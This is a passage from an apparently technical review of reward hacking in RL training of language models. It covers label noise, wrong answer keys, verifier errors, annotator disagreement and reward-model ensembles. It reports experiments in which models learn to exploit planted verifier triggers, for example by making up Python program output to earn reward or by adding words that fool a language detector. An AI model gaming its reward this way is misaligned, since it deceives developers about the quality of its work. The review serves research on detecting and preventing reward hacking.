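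*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in a simulated robot task. A small language model (Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters) read a description of a robot pushing a cube past an object and gave a probability to each of 12 outcomes. The researchers worked out the true frequencies by simulating 80 variations of each push. They first trained the model until it was accurate, then continued training it on comparisons from a truthful judge.

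Before training on the comparisons, the model assigned 0.8% of its probability to outcomes that never occurred in the 80 variations. After Bradley–Terry training with 64 comparisons per push, it assigned them 39% to 43%. More comparisons didn't help, because the model was approaching the optimum of its training objective, which the researchers had computed in advance. When the model was trained on the same comparisons with a loss that accounted for how the judge chose, it assigned those outcomes about 0.6%.

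The model still usually ranked the right outcome as most likely, so a test of its top answer would have missed most of the damage. But it overestimated danger, and with the safety threshold chosen for the original model, it wrongly rejected about 13% of pushes, up from 1.7%. Four physically impossible outcomes accounted for part of this. When the researchers removed them, an excess of about 29 percentage points of probability remained on outcomes that never occurred, though the average harm to decisions became small. The experiment covers only one task and one small model. The original theorem also has to be applied carefully here, because when the compared outcomes came mostly from the model's own predictions, even the order of the optimal scores differed from the Borda count in 107 of 153 cases.

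The robot's judge had no tastes or values, and the hidden context was what had happened. The training also spread probability out, whereas a small β concentrates it. In both cases, though, a score measures success in comparisons. A compromise between two camps can score highly even if nobody thinks it is the best answer, and a policy with a small β will then give that answer to almost everyone.

### Is one-sidedness reward hacking?

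A policy that answers A 98% of the time has maximised the objective its developers wrote, and A scores higher because more people chose it, so there is a good case that the policy hasn't found a loophole. If it knows nothing about the user, always answering A matches a randomly chosen annotator 60% of the time, while answering A and B in proportion to the votes would match only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). And if the four votes for B were mistakes, concentrating on A filters them out. Slocum and colleagues make this point about the Anthropic data, where raters disagree 37% of the time and much of the variation may be random error. Their method for keeping responses diverse lost quality when they pushed it too far, and they think such noise could partly explain the loss.

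The case for calling this reward hacking depends on what the developers wanted the reward to measure. If they wanted the average benefit to users, the admissions chatbot fits the definition of hacking as optimisation that raises the training reward while the true reward falls. It gained reward by dropping information that helped low-income users far more than its absence helped the others. If the developers wanted answers that reflect the range of opinion, moving from 60% to 98% also raises the reward while taking the policy further from the goal. On this view it doesn't matter that the policy used no trick, since the boat that circled for power-ups was also just maximising the score it was given.

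The second argument is stronger when the votes express lasting differences in need or value, while the first is stronger when they are imperfect evidence about a fact or when one answer has to serve everyone. The remedy matters more than the label. Patching a verifier or hiring more careful annotators won't change a policy that has correctly learned which side won the vote. Developers would have to change how they combine the votes, how strongly they optimise, or what information the policy has about the user.

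The distinction is harder to maintain when the majority prefers a feature, such as length, rather than a particular answer. A reward model may then reward length itself, and the policy can score higher by adding words that even the majority would not have voted for.

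## Which wrong or disputed labels a policy can exploit

A policy can exploit a faulty reward only if it produces responses that trigger the fault, and does so often enough for training to reinforce them. Many wrong labels don't meet these conditions. Some errors occur at random, so the policy can't make them more frequent by changing its responses. Others reward an answer that the policy never gives. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey of verifier errors that the structure of an error affects training more than its rate does.

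An error is *random* if its probability depends only on whether the response is good or bad. It is *systematic* if its probability also depends on another property of the prompt or response, such as a format or a keyword. An *exploitable* error is a systematic false positive whose trigger the policy can produce often enough for training to reinforce. A 6–4 vote can lead to any of these errors, depending on how the developer turns the votes into a reward.

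### Random errors weaken the signal

Suppose a verifier makes random errors, with a false-positive rate FPR and a false-negative rate FNR. A good response then earns 1 − FNR on average, and a bad one earns FPR. The difference is

J = (1 − FNR) − FPR = 1 − FPR − FNR

Statisticians call J Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to quality, and negative for one that accepts bad responses more often than good ones. In a large GRPO group, the average advantage of the good responses minus that of the bad ones is J / σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards.

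If the verifier flips 40% of rewards at random, J is 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2. When half the responses are good, σ is 0.5 with or without the flips, so the gap between the advantages of good and bad responses falls from 2 to 0.4. The policy still moves towards good responses, but at a fifth of the speed.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use this gap to model how training changes p, the share of bad responses to a prompt:

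dp/dt = −η (J / σ) p² (1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate. As long as the policy gives both good and bad responses, the direction of change depends only on the sign of J. Bad responses disappear if J is positive and replace the good ones if it is negative. If J is zero, there is no systematic change. Random errors therefore affect how long training takes but not where it ends, provided J stays positive.

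False negatives slow training most near the end. Doubling the training time eventually cuts the share of bad responses to a quarter if rewards are perfect, but only to half if there are any false negatives. In the same model, a policy that starts with no good responses never finds one.

### How many random errors training tolerates

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Python tasks with different amounts of artificial error. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. The final scores still differed because training stopped after two passes through the data. Gupta and Joshi report that at J = 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards. A KL penalty changes the prediction because the policy then settles at a mixture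 of good and bad responses that depends on J, so longer training may not close the gap.

The best-known evidence for tolerance comes from an experiment by Lv and colleagues (2025), which Gupta and Joshi describe. They flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, so that wrong answers to those questions earned a reward and right ones earned nothing. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 75.85% without flips. At 50% flips, where J is zero, it learned nothing.

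But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped only 30% of the questions. J was still 0.4, so the theory predicted only slower learning. How much noise a model tolerates seems to depend on what it can already do. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that models already strong at a task performed reasonably well, or even improved, when their rewards were random.

Some of these gains may reflect what a model learned before reinforcement learning began. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Given the first 60% of each problem, the same model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model, so the Qwen model had probably seen many of the problems before. Of the 46 surveyed studies that train a policy, 44 use Qwen models, so the evidence for tolerance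 of wrong labels depends heavily on one family of models.

### A wrong key matters only if the policy can produce it

Most wrong keys reward the same wrong answer each time the item comes up, rather than flipping at random. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong key *active* if the policy gives that answer a probability above zero and *inactive* if the probability is zero. An active key trains the policy to repeat the wrong answer, while an inactive key wastes the prompt because no rollout can match it.

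Language models rarely give any answer a probability of exactly zero, so reinforcement depends on whether the answer turns up among the rollouts. An answer with a probability of 1% appears in about 8% of groups of eight rollouts. When it does appear, GRPO reinforces it strongly, since a single rewarded rollout among eight has an advantage of +2.65.

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems and replaced some of the answer keys with errors. Inactive errors were strings that the model was unlikely to write. Active errors were wrong answers taken from the model's own current rollouts, which guaranteed that the policy could produce them. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks and on three tests of other knowledge and reasoning, which were 24.8 and 27.7 before training.

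| Wrong keys | Mathematics, inactive | Mathematics, active | Other tests, inactive | Other tests, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 | 58.0 | 52.6 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 | 57.2 | 49.1 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 | 54.7 | 46.7 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 | 51.8 | 25.8 |

Active errors did more damage at every level, and at 90% they left the model worse than before training. On mathematics, though, the gap was 6.3 points at 10% and 0.6 at 50%. Random variation between training runs may explain some of this.

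Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem about wind pressure on a sail. The answer is the cube root of 2,048, or about 12.7, but the label was 12.8. Training with that label raised the model's score on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 74.8%. Training with the more accurate 12.7 raised it to 73.4%, so the small error did no visible harm.

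The researchers then tried two badly wrong keys. The model sometimes answered 4 without any training, and with 4 as the key it reached only 57.0%. With 929725, which it practically never wrote, it reached 64.4%. That is close to the 65.4% it reached when the researchers removed the reward term but kept the rest of the training objective, including a term that encourages varied outputs. Rewarding a wrong answer that the model could reach was therefore worse than giving no reward. These are the best scores during training from what appear to be single runs, but the pattern fits the results for 800 problems.

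Experiments with images gave a similar result. In *From Exploration to Exploitation*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small vision-language model with random wrong keys on two tasks. In the first, the model pointed to items on a computer screen, and each wrong key was a random box elsewhere on the screen. With every key wrong, the model scored 71.0%, almost the same as its 70.6% before training. In the second, the model named a pet's breed, and each wrong key was a different breed. With every key wrong, accuracy fell from 59.2% to 54.7%. One plausible reason for the difference is that a model can more easily match a wrong key when it chooses from a short list. Training still improved both scores when up to 80% of the keys were wrong.

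### Why the same rewards look robust and destructive

On this account, wrong keys do the most harm when they match mistakes the model already makes. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested this with a data set that earlier researchers had built from a model's wrong answers and trained on with little loss of accuracy. Zhu and Kang found that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong keys were right. Some matched the original key in a different format, and others were valid solutions missing from an original key that listed only one. GPT-5 Pro identified such incomplete keys for 9.0% of the data, so even in mathematics, correct answers can be marked wrong.

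After removing these items, Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 12,769 problems whose answer keys were all wrong. It scored 8.5 to 10 points below the same model trained on correct keys, and no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in the required box. During training it received 149% more reward on the wrong keys than on the correct ones, because it already tended to give those wrong answers.

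Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, also used each model's most frequent wrong answer as the answer key, but reached a milder conclusion. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of keys wrong. Llama models in those subjects, and Qwen models on graph problems, got worse once 50% of keys were wrong. Llama's training reward in mathematics rose almost identically whatever the share of wrong keys, which suggests that Llama was memorising the keys whether or not they were correct.

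The two sets of results conflict less than the words "robust" and "destructive" imply. Gupta and Joshi explain much of the disagreement in the literature by the kind of error. Random flips partly cancel out, while wrong keys that match the model's own mistakes push it in the same direction each time. The apparent damage also depends on the comparison, since a model can improve a great deal on its starting point and still finish well short of one trained on correct keys. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, a model trained with active errors in half of the keys scored 35.5 in mathematics, 10.7 points above the starting point but 9 below the score with 10% inactive errors.

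One of Zhu and Kang's results fits the division into active and inactive keys less well. When they used random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as keys, the model fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting level, even though it should rarely have matched them. Perhaps the few matches came from responses that guessed a plausible number, and GRPO then reinforced guessing. If so, a key that sound reasoning would almost never reach can still reinforce a bad habit.

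Real annotation errors can also reduce accuracy. Zhu and Kang checked 600 training items that ask a model to translate a question into a database query, and corrected 372 of them. They attribute such errors partly to ambiguous language. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the original answer keys than on the corrected ones. A method that can undo some of the damage from random errors didn't consistently help with these.

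### Errors that a policy learns to trigger

A wrong answer key affects only one item, but if a verifier accepts any response containing a certain word, the policy can exploit that error on every item. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted such errors in a verifier and observed what two models learned.

The task was arithmetic with decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Because a computer can check every sum exactly, the researchers could follow the true reward while training on the faulty one. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for up to 500 steps, with 64 new questions per step and four rollouts per question. The algorithm was DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Each run had one planted error:

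| Verifier | Qwen, correct answers | OLMo, correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common mathematical format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
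| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, the models were right about 21% and 16% of the time.

Systematic false negatives mostly delayed improvement, because the policy learned to avoid them. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repetitive words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers. Both models then improved at arithmetic.

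When "Certainly" triggered the reward, the policy learned to open with that word and then usually did the sum correctly. Soon nearly every rollout earned a reward, so the advantages shrank to nothing and progress stopped. When "python" triggered the reward, the policy learned to write a short program and make up its output, which earned a perfect reward even though almost all the answers were wrong.

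To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues define the *conditional advantage* of a trigger t:

C(t) = average of A\*(y) over all rollouts y that contain t

A\* is the GRPO advantage a rollout would have if the verifier made no errors. Suppose one of four rollouts is correct, so its true advantage is +1.73 and the others have −0.58 each. C is +0.58 if the trigger appears in the correct rollout and one wrong one, and −0.58 if it appears in two wrong ones. A positive C means responses with the trigger tend to be better than average, so rewarding them does less harm.

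The researchers then repeated the experiment with three-word phrases as triggers, training a separate OLMo model for each. Four of the phrases show how a trigger's starting frequency and its conditional advantage combine:

| Trigger phrase | Share of rollouts at the start | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
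| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |

The phrase "reason step by" comes from the prompt, which the policy learned to repeat instead of answering. "Let me verify" had nearly the same conditional advantage but was rarer, and the policy stopped using it before it could spread. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread even when they were fairly rare, because they appeared alongside correct answers. Training then plateaued.

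The overall error rate at the start did not reliably predict any of this. For some triggers that led to collapse, J was initially close to 1. As the policy learned to use these triggers, the false-positive rate rose towards 1 and J fell towards 0. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer halved the accepted range and so lowered the initial error rate, but it also made the results worse. The researchers suggest that a one-sided range taught the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

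Some triggers did no harm. An instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model learned normally with the trigger "python" because it never wrote the word in training. When the trigger worked only 80% of the time, it delayed training considerably but no longer caused complete collapse. At 50%, the models ignored it and learned almost as well as with a perfect verifier.

Egashira and colleagues don't explain the half-time result, but the average rewards suggest a reason. A made-up program output earned about 0.5, while a policy that had learned arithmetic could earn about 0.9. At the start, when only a fifth of answers were right, making up outputs would have earned a higher reward. The models presumably learned enough arithmetic before made-up outputs could become common.

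These errors were planted in one simple task. The patterns held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, but ordinary verifiers may not contain a trigger that is so easy to find. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of programming tests that accepted some wrong programs. These false acceptances inflated the training reward, but they didn't become more common over 800 steps and didn't affect accuracy on new problems.

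### Three ways to reward the 6–4 item

None of these experiments trained a policy on items with a recorded split vote, so applying their results to the running example is an inference. The outcome should depend on how the developer turns the split into a reward. The table compares three set-ups. In the last one, the surface feature is whether a response has headings.

| Set-up | Reward for A | Reward for B | What the policy can use on other contested items |
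|---|---|---|---|
| A fresh annotator judges each rollout | 0.6 on average | 0.4 on average | The answer that most annotators prefer |
| One annotator's answer becomes the key | Always 1 or always 0 | The opposite | Usually nothing |
| A judge accepts any response with headings when opinion is split | 1 with headings, otherwise 0 | 1 with headings, otherwise 0 | Headings |

**A fresh annotator for each rollout.** If A, the majority's answer, counts as correct, a randomly chosen annotator rejects A 40% of the time and accepts B 40% of the time, so J is 0.2. When one rollout gives A, another gives B, and separate annotators judge them, A alone earns a reward 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6) and B alone does 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). Otherwise, the two earn the same reward. The difference between these rates is again 0.2.

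The theory and the experiments with random flips both suggest that the policy will slowly learn to answer A. By the standard of the four who prefer B, J is −0.2, and the same training makes the policy slowly collapse to the wrong answer. But the policy has no trick to find, because nothing except choosing A raises its chance of a reward.

**One annotator's answer as the key.** If 60% of annotators answer A and 40% answer B, the key has a 40% chance of being B, and it then stays fixed. The policy can probably produce both answers, since competent people give both. If the majority is right, a key of B is therefore an active wrong label, and the policy can learn to answer B on that item. Over many such items, about 60% of keys match the majority answer and 40% the minority answer, like the questions with flipped rewards in the experiment by Lv and colleagues.

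Memorising that one item's key is B helps on other items only if the keys follow a pattern. For example, if one annotator labelled all the medical questions and another all the legal ones, the policy could learn each annotator's preferences by topic. Without such a pattern, the experiments with wrong keys suggest that the policy becomes less accurate and memorises some keys, but doesn't learn a general way to earn rewards.

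Suppose the judge checks the answer on clear items but, where opinion is split, accepts any response with headings and rejects any without. Adding headings then changes the reward from 0 to 1 on every contested item, whichever answer the policy gives. This error is systematic, so the policy can exploit it on many items with the same easy change.

If headings don't make the answers worse, the results for "Certainly" suggest that training would plateau and the policy would learn nothing more about the merits of A and B. The clear items would probably keep the policy accurate elsewhere. Egashira and colleagues found something similar when they replaced the faulty verifier with a perfect one on every tenth step. Training mostly recovered from the errors that had caused plateaus, but in most cases the policy kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. A developer who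 measured accuracy only on clear items might therefore not notice the problem.

An unreliable judge may not prevent this. Suppose the judge rewards headings on half of the split cases and follows a randomly chosen annotator on the rest. With headings, A earns an average of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 and B earns 0.7. Without them, A earns 0.3 and B earns 0.2. Adding headings raises the reward by 0.5, while choosing A over B raises it by only 0.1. In the arithmetic task, correct answers earned more than a trigger that worked half the time, but here no response without headings earns more than 0.3.

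To exploit a wrong label, the policy still has to discover the feature that the label rewards. When Egashira and colleagues made the verifier accept responses within a certain range of lengths, the policy mostly failed to exploit the error, though it did better when the range was wide or close to its usual length. Gupta and Joshi report that policies never exploited two of the eight biases that researchers had planted in AI judges. Policies probably discover headings, confident openings and longer answers more easily, because their rollouts already vary in these features.

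### Prompt selection can favour contested items

Developers often drop prompts that a policy always or never gets right, because these produce zero advantage. Rahman and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each prompt and kept only the prompts with between 1 and 15 correct responses. This saves computation, but it probably also raises the share of contested prompts in the training data.

Suppose a filter drops any prompt whose 16 responses all match the answer key or all miss it. If the policy answers A to a contested question on 60% of rollouts, the chance that the filter drops the question is below 0.1%, whether the key is A or B. The filter keeps only about 15% of easy problems, which the policy solves 99% of the time, and the same share of hard problems, which it solves 1% of the time. Take 1,000 prompts, of which 100 are contested, 300 easy, 300 hard and 300 solved half the time. The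 filter would keep about 489, including all the contested ones, whose share would rise from 10% to about 20%.

This depends on the policy's answers being divided too. If the policy always answers A, a contested item looks easy when the key is A and impossible when the key is B, and the filter drops it in both cases.

Two problems from the study by Wang and colleagues fit the inference. The study ranked 1,209 problems by how much the model's accuracy on each varied during training, on the idea that problems with more variation teach the most. The sail problem, whose key is slightly wrong, came first. A problem whose wrong key the model almost never produced came 1,207th. Selecting the top-ranked problems therefore removes wrong keys that the model almost never produces, but may keep those it does produce. Two examples can't establish how often that happens, and the sail problem was very useful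 for training despite its key.

### Letting the policy correct the key

Yang and colleagues propose Online Label Refinement, a method for correcting wrong keys during training. In each pass through the data, it records the most common answer among the policy's rollouts for an item (the majority answer) and the share of rollouts that gave it. After an initial period (five passes worked best in most tests), it replaces the stored key with the majority answer if the share has been rising faster than a set threshold and the same answer was also the most frequent majority answer in earlier passes.

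The method relies on skills carrying over between problems. As the policy learns from items with correct keys, it also starts to find the right answers to items with wrong keys. With half of the keys wrong, the method raised the average mathematics score from 35.5 to 41.9 for active errors and from 36.1 to 44.9 for inactive errors. The majority answer was right for more than 90% of the items the method selected.

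These results assume one correct answer per problem. On the 6–4 item, suppose the stored key is B but the policy leans towards A, and training on similar items strengthens this tendency. If A's share rises quickly enough, the method will change the key to A. B will then earn no reward, although the annotator who chose it made no mistake. The opposite can happen if the key is A and the policy leans towards B. In either case, training on the original key may outweigh the policy's leaning, and the key will stay. The method can't distinguish correcting a wrong label from replacing a valid one, because the policy's answers become more consistent in both cases.

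The method selected more than 40% of the items with correct keys, as well as more than 40% of those with wrong keys. Selecting a correctly keyed item is harmless when the policy's answer matches the key, but selecting so many items gives the method many chances to override annotators on contested ones. A developer could exclude items with a recorded split vote, or store both answers. Storing both would stop the verifier from rejecting B, but the policy might still stop giving B. In the model that Rad and colleagues analyse, a policy with several correct answers ends up giving only the one it favoured at the start.

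## Experiments on disagreement and over-optimisation in preference training

In RLHF, a disputed label can affect more than its own item because the reward model generalises from it to responses that nobody has judged. Most experiments on this problem imitate disagreement by reversing some labels at random, which takes little effort and leaves a known right answer to measure against.

The experiments optimise against the reward model in two main ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm widely used in RLHF, changes the policy itself. A larger n or more PPO steps means stronger optimisation. Over-optimisation has begun when the reward still rises but an independent measure of quality falls.

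### Flipped labels in AlpacaFarm

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built AlpacaFarm, a simulator for studying RLHF without paying annotators. It simulated 13 annotators by giving different prompts to three OpenAI models. One prompt told GPT-4 to prefer long answers, and another told it to prefer short ones. To imitate people's inconsistency, the simulator also flipped 25% of the labels.

With labels from real crowdworkers, win rates rose and then fell as optimisation continued. Labels from the simulator reproduced this pattern, but labels from a single GPT-4 prompt did not. The researchers also measured how often one label from each source differed from the majority of three others.

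| Source of labels | Difference from the majority | Over-optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| One GPT-4 prompt | 10% | No |
| 13 simulated annotators | 26% | No |
| Crowdworkers | 35% | Yes |
| 13 simulated annotators, 25% of labels flipped | 43% | Yes |

A further test with best-of-n sampling separated the effect of flipping labels from the effect of using varied annotators. Without flips, win rates kept rising with n, even with all 13 annotators. Adding flips to the single GPT-4 prompt seemed enough to cause over-optimisation, though the effect was strongest with flips and 13 annotators together. The researchers also tried flipping 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of labels. Over-optimisation first appeared at 25% and was generally worse at 35%.

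Dubois and colleagues conclude that flips matter most, but the flips added more disagreement than the 13 annotators did. If a perfectly consistent annotator's labels flip 25% of the time, one label differs from the majority of three others about 33% of the time. A more varied group of annotators might also have caused over-optimisation.

Consistent labels weren't enough to produce the best policy. In human-judged comparisons with an older OpenAI model, the policy trained on labels from a single GPT-4 prompt won 50% of the time, and the one trained on the noisy simulator's labels won 43%. The policy trained on crowdworkers' labels won 55%, although those labels were much less consistent than GPT-4's.

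Later experiments with flipped labels had similar results. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) flipped 30% of labels and found that quality fell late in PPO training. The resulting policy had a win rate of 48.7%, compared with 74.3% for one trained with clean labels. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), flipping 15% of labels lowered final quality under every algorithm tested.

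### Why a random flip is not a disagreement

If a share p of annotators prefers A and a share f of labels flips at random, the share of labels for A becomes

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f

If 25% of labels are flipped at random (f = 0.25), a unanimous vote for A becomes 75% and a 60% majority becomes 55%. The Bradley–Terry reward gap for the 60% majority shrinks from 0.41 to 0.20, but A stays ahead. Flip rates below 50% weaken the signal without reversing it, as a verifier's random errors do, so with unlimited data they would do little harm to the ranking.

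When data is limited, flips matter because they make each label less informative. For close calls, the information in a label is multiplied by about (1 − 2f)², where f is the flip rate. AlpacaFarm's 10,000 comparisons would then carry about as much information as 4,200 clean ones at 17.5% flips, 2,500 at 25% and 900 at 35%. The experiment may therefore mostly show that a reward model trained on too little information is easy to over-optimise. Training on 2,500 clean comparisons would test this explanation.

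Genuine disagreement doesn't average out as random flips do. If four people in ten prefer short answers, collecting more votes only measures that share more precisely. Random flips also affect clear pairs as often as close ones, whereas people disagree more about some pairs than others.

Complete reversals may also be a poor model of how annotators differ. For *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained staff and outside annotators judged 209 pairs, with ties allowed. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. In the remaining quarter, one group chose a winner and the other chose a tie. Individual annotators may well contradict each other more often than the groups did.

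Two papers model preference flips more realistically. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) makes flips more likely when the two options are close, and *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates the probability of a flip from the content of each pair. But both methods still start from a single original preference for each pair, so neither represents two groups who want different things.

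### Averaging several reward models

An *ensemble* combines the scores of several reward models, in the hope that if one model scores a bad response too highly, the others won't. Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested ensembles in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), with clean labels and with 25% of labels flipped. They used a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judgment to label the training pairs, then trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models on those labels.

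With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 responses, ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with flipped ones. When labels were flipped, averaging the five scores still led to over-optimisation. Two conservative rules prevented it: taking the lowest of the five scores, and penalising responses on which the scores differed.

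Under PPO, preventing over-optimisation with a single reward model required a KL penalty of 0.2, which greatly reduced quality. With the conservative ensembles, a penalty of only 0.01 was enough, and quality did not drop notably.

All five reward models had trained on the same labels, including the flipped ones, and differed only in their random starting weights and data order. Correct labels in one model therefore couldn't offset wrong labels in another. The ensemble probably helped because each network generalised differently from the mislabelled pairs.

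Coste and colleagues based their set-up on earlier work by Gao and colleagues, who had found persistent over-optimisation without any label noise. So disagreement isn't necessary for over-optimisation, because a small reward model can score responses wrongly even when the labels it was trained on are perfectly consistent.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out which errors averaging can remove. Suppose J evaluators make errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ. The variance of the ensemble's error is then

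σ² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

If the evaluators' errors are independent, averaging ten evaluators reduces the variance to 0.10σ². If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, ten evaluators reduce it only to 0.55σ², and even a thousand can't reduce it below 0.50σ². In one of the paper's tests on real models, four evaluators reduced the variance about as much as 1.5 independent ones would.

Comparing the evaluators can't reveal errors they all share. If they all give a response 8 out of 10, it may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and have a feature that they all overrate. Telling these cases apart takes outside evidence, such as fresh human judgments.

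Afrin and Shihab also tested averaging on school mathematics problems, where a program could check the answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and reward models chose one. Averaging the scores of five reward models raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points over using a single model (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also reduced how much the reward models overrated the chosen answer. More elaborate ways of combining the scores did not clearly beat the plain average. The ensemble still chose a correct answer for only 10% of the test problems, although about 37% had at least one correct answer among the 32. The model that wrote the answers was very weak, so the gain may not be the same size with stronger models.

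These results suggest that averaging won't help much with a preference that most annotators share. Suppose five reward models each learn from a different group of annotators, but six in ten people in every group prefer answers with headings. All five models will tend to reward headings, so a policy can exploit headings as easily against the ensemble as against a single reward model.

### Training on high, low and mixed agreement

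In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) used real votes instead of flipped labels. They started from 64,832 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts and kept the pairs that more than one person had judged. Votes on these pairs ranged from an 11–11 split to a unanimous 22–0. They then built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, a balanced mixture, and a random sample.

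They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other comparisons. The mixed set gave the highest accuracy and the low-agreement set clearly the lowest. The low-agreement result is unsurprising because the winning label in an 11–11 pair is arbitrary. The random set gave similar accuracy to the mixed one, so the study gives little reason to prefer a deliberate mixture to an ordinary sample.

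The reward models also learned to reward different things. Gooding and Mansoor compared the models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. In the table, 1 means the reward model ranked summaries exactly as the experts did, and 0 means there was no relationship between the two rankings.

| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
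| High agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Mixed | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The mixed set produced the best reward model for coherence and relevance, but a much worse one for factual consistency than the high-agreement set. A policy trained against the mixed set's reward model might learn to write well-organised summaries that contain false statements. However, the table gives no margins of error, and the random set's much higher score for consistency suggests that chance may explain part of the difference.

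The researchers then used each reward model to train a small summarisation model. The mixed set again gave the best results and the low-agreement set the worst. But the researchers measured quality with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference summary. ROUGE can miss a false statement that uses the same words as the reference, so the study can't show whether any of the policies gained reward while becoming less accurate.

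In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also studied real disagreement between raters. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender. About three people rated each response, and they gave different ratings in 85% of cases. The researchers then trained seven language models with DPO on five versions of the toxicity ratings.

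| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| One person's rating | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information, but the amount of data may explain some of the differences. Keeping every rating gave 5,475 training ratings for 1,761 responses, while the full-agreement version used only a small fraction of the responses. The average rating is a fairer comparison because it also gives one label per response, and it did nearly as well as keeping every rating.

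The study doesn't test over-optimisation. GPT-4o mini scored the toxicity of the finished models, which doesn't show whether they were gaining reward in ways people would reject. *RE-PO* (2025) has the same limitation. It applied DPO to preferences from MultiPref's 227 annotators, weighting each annotator by estimated reliability. This raised the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 from 39.3% to 44.4%, but a finished model's win rate can't show when or why its quality stopped improving.

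### Does averaging people's preferences invite reward hacking?

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that combining many people's preferences makes a reward "particularly vulnerable" to hacking, because averaging inconsistent signals creates misleading correlations that policies learn to exploit. This position paper has no experiments of its own and cites no source for this argument. Its nearby citations support two other claims, that reward models are uncertain about unfamiliar inputs and that policies exploit reward models' flaws.

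One of those citations is the survey by Wang and colleagues, which proposes a "proxy compression hypothesis". Under this hypothesis, when developers reduce many human values to a single score, the score keeps easily measured features such as length, and the policy amplifies them. The hypothesis is about combining criteria rather than combining different people's judgements. Even if ten annotators agreed about everything, they would care about accuracy, tone and safety, and a single score would have to combine all three.

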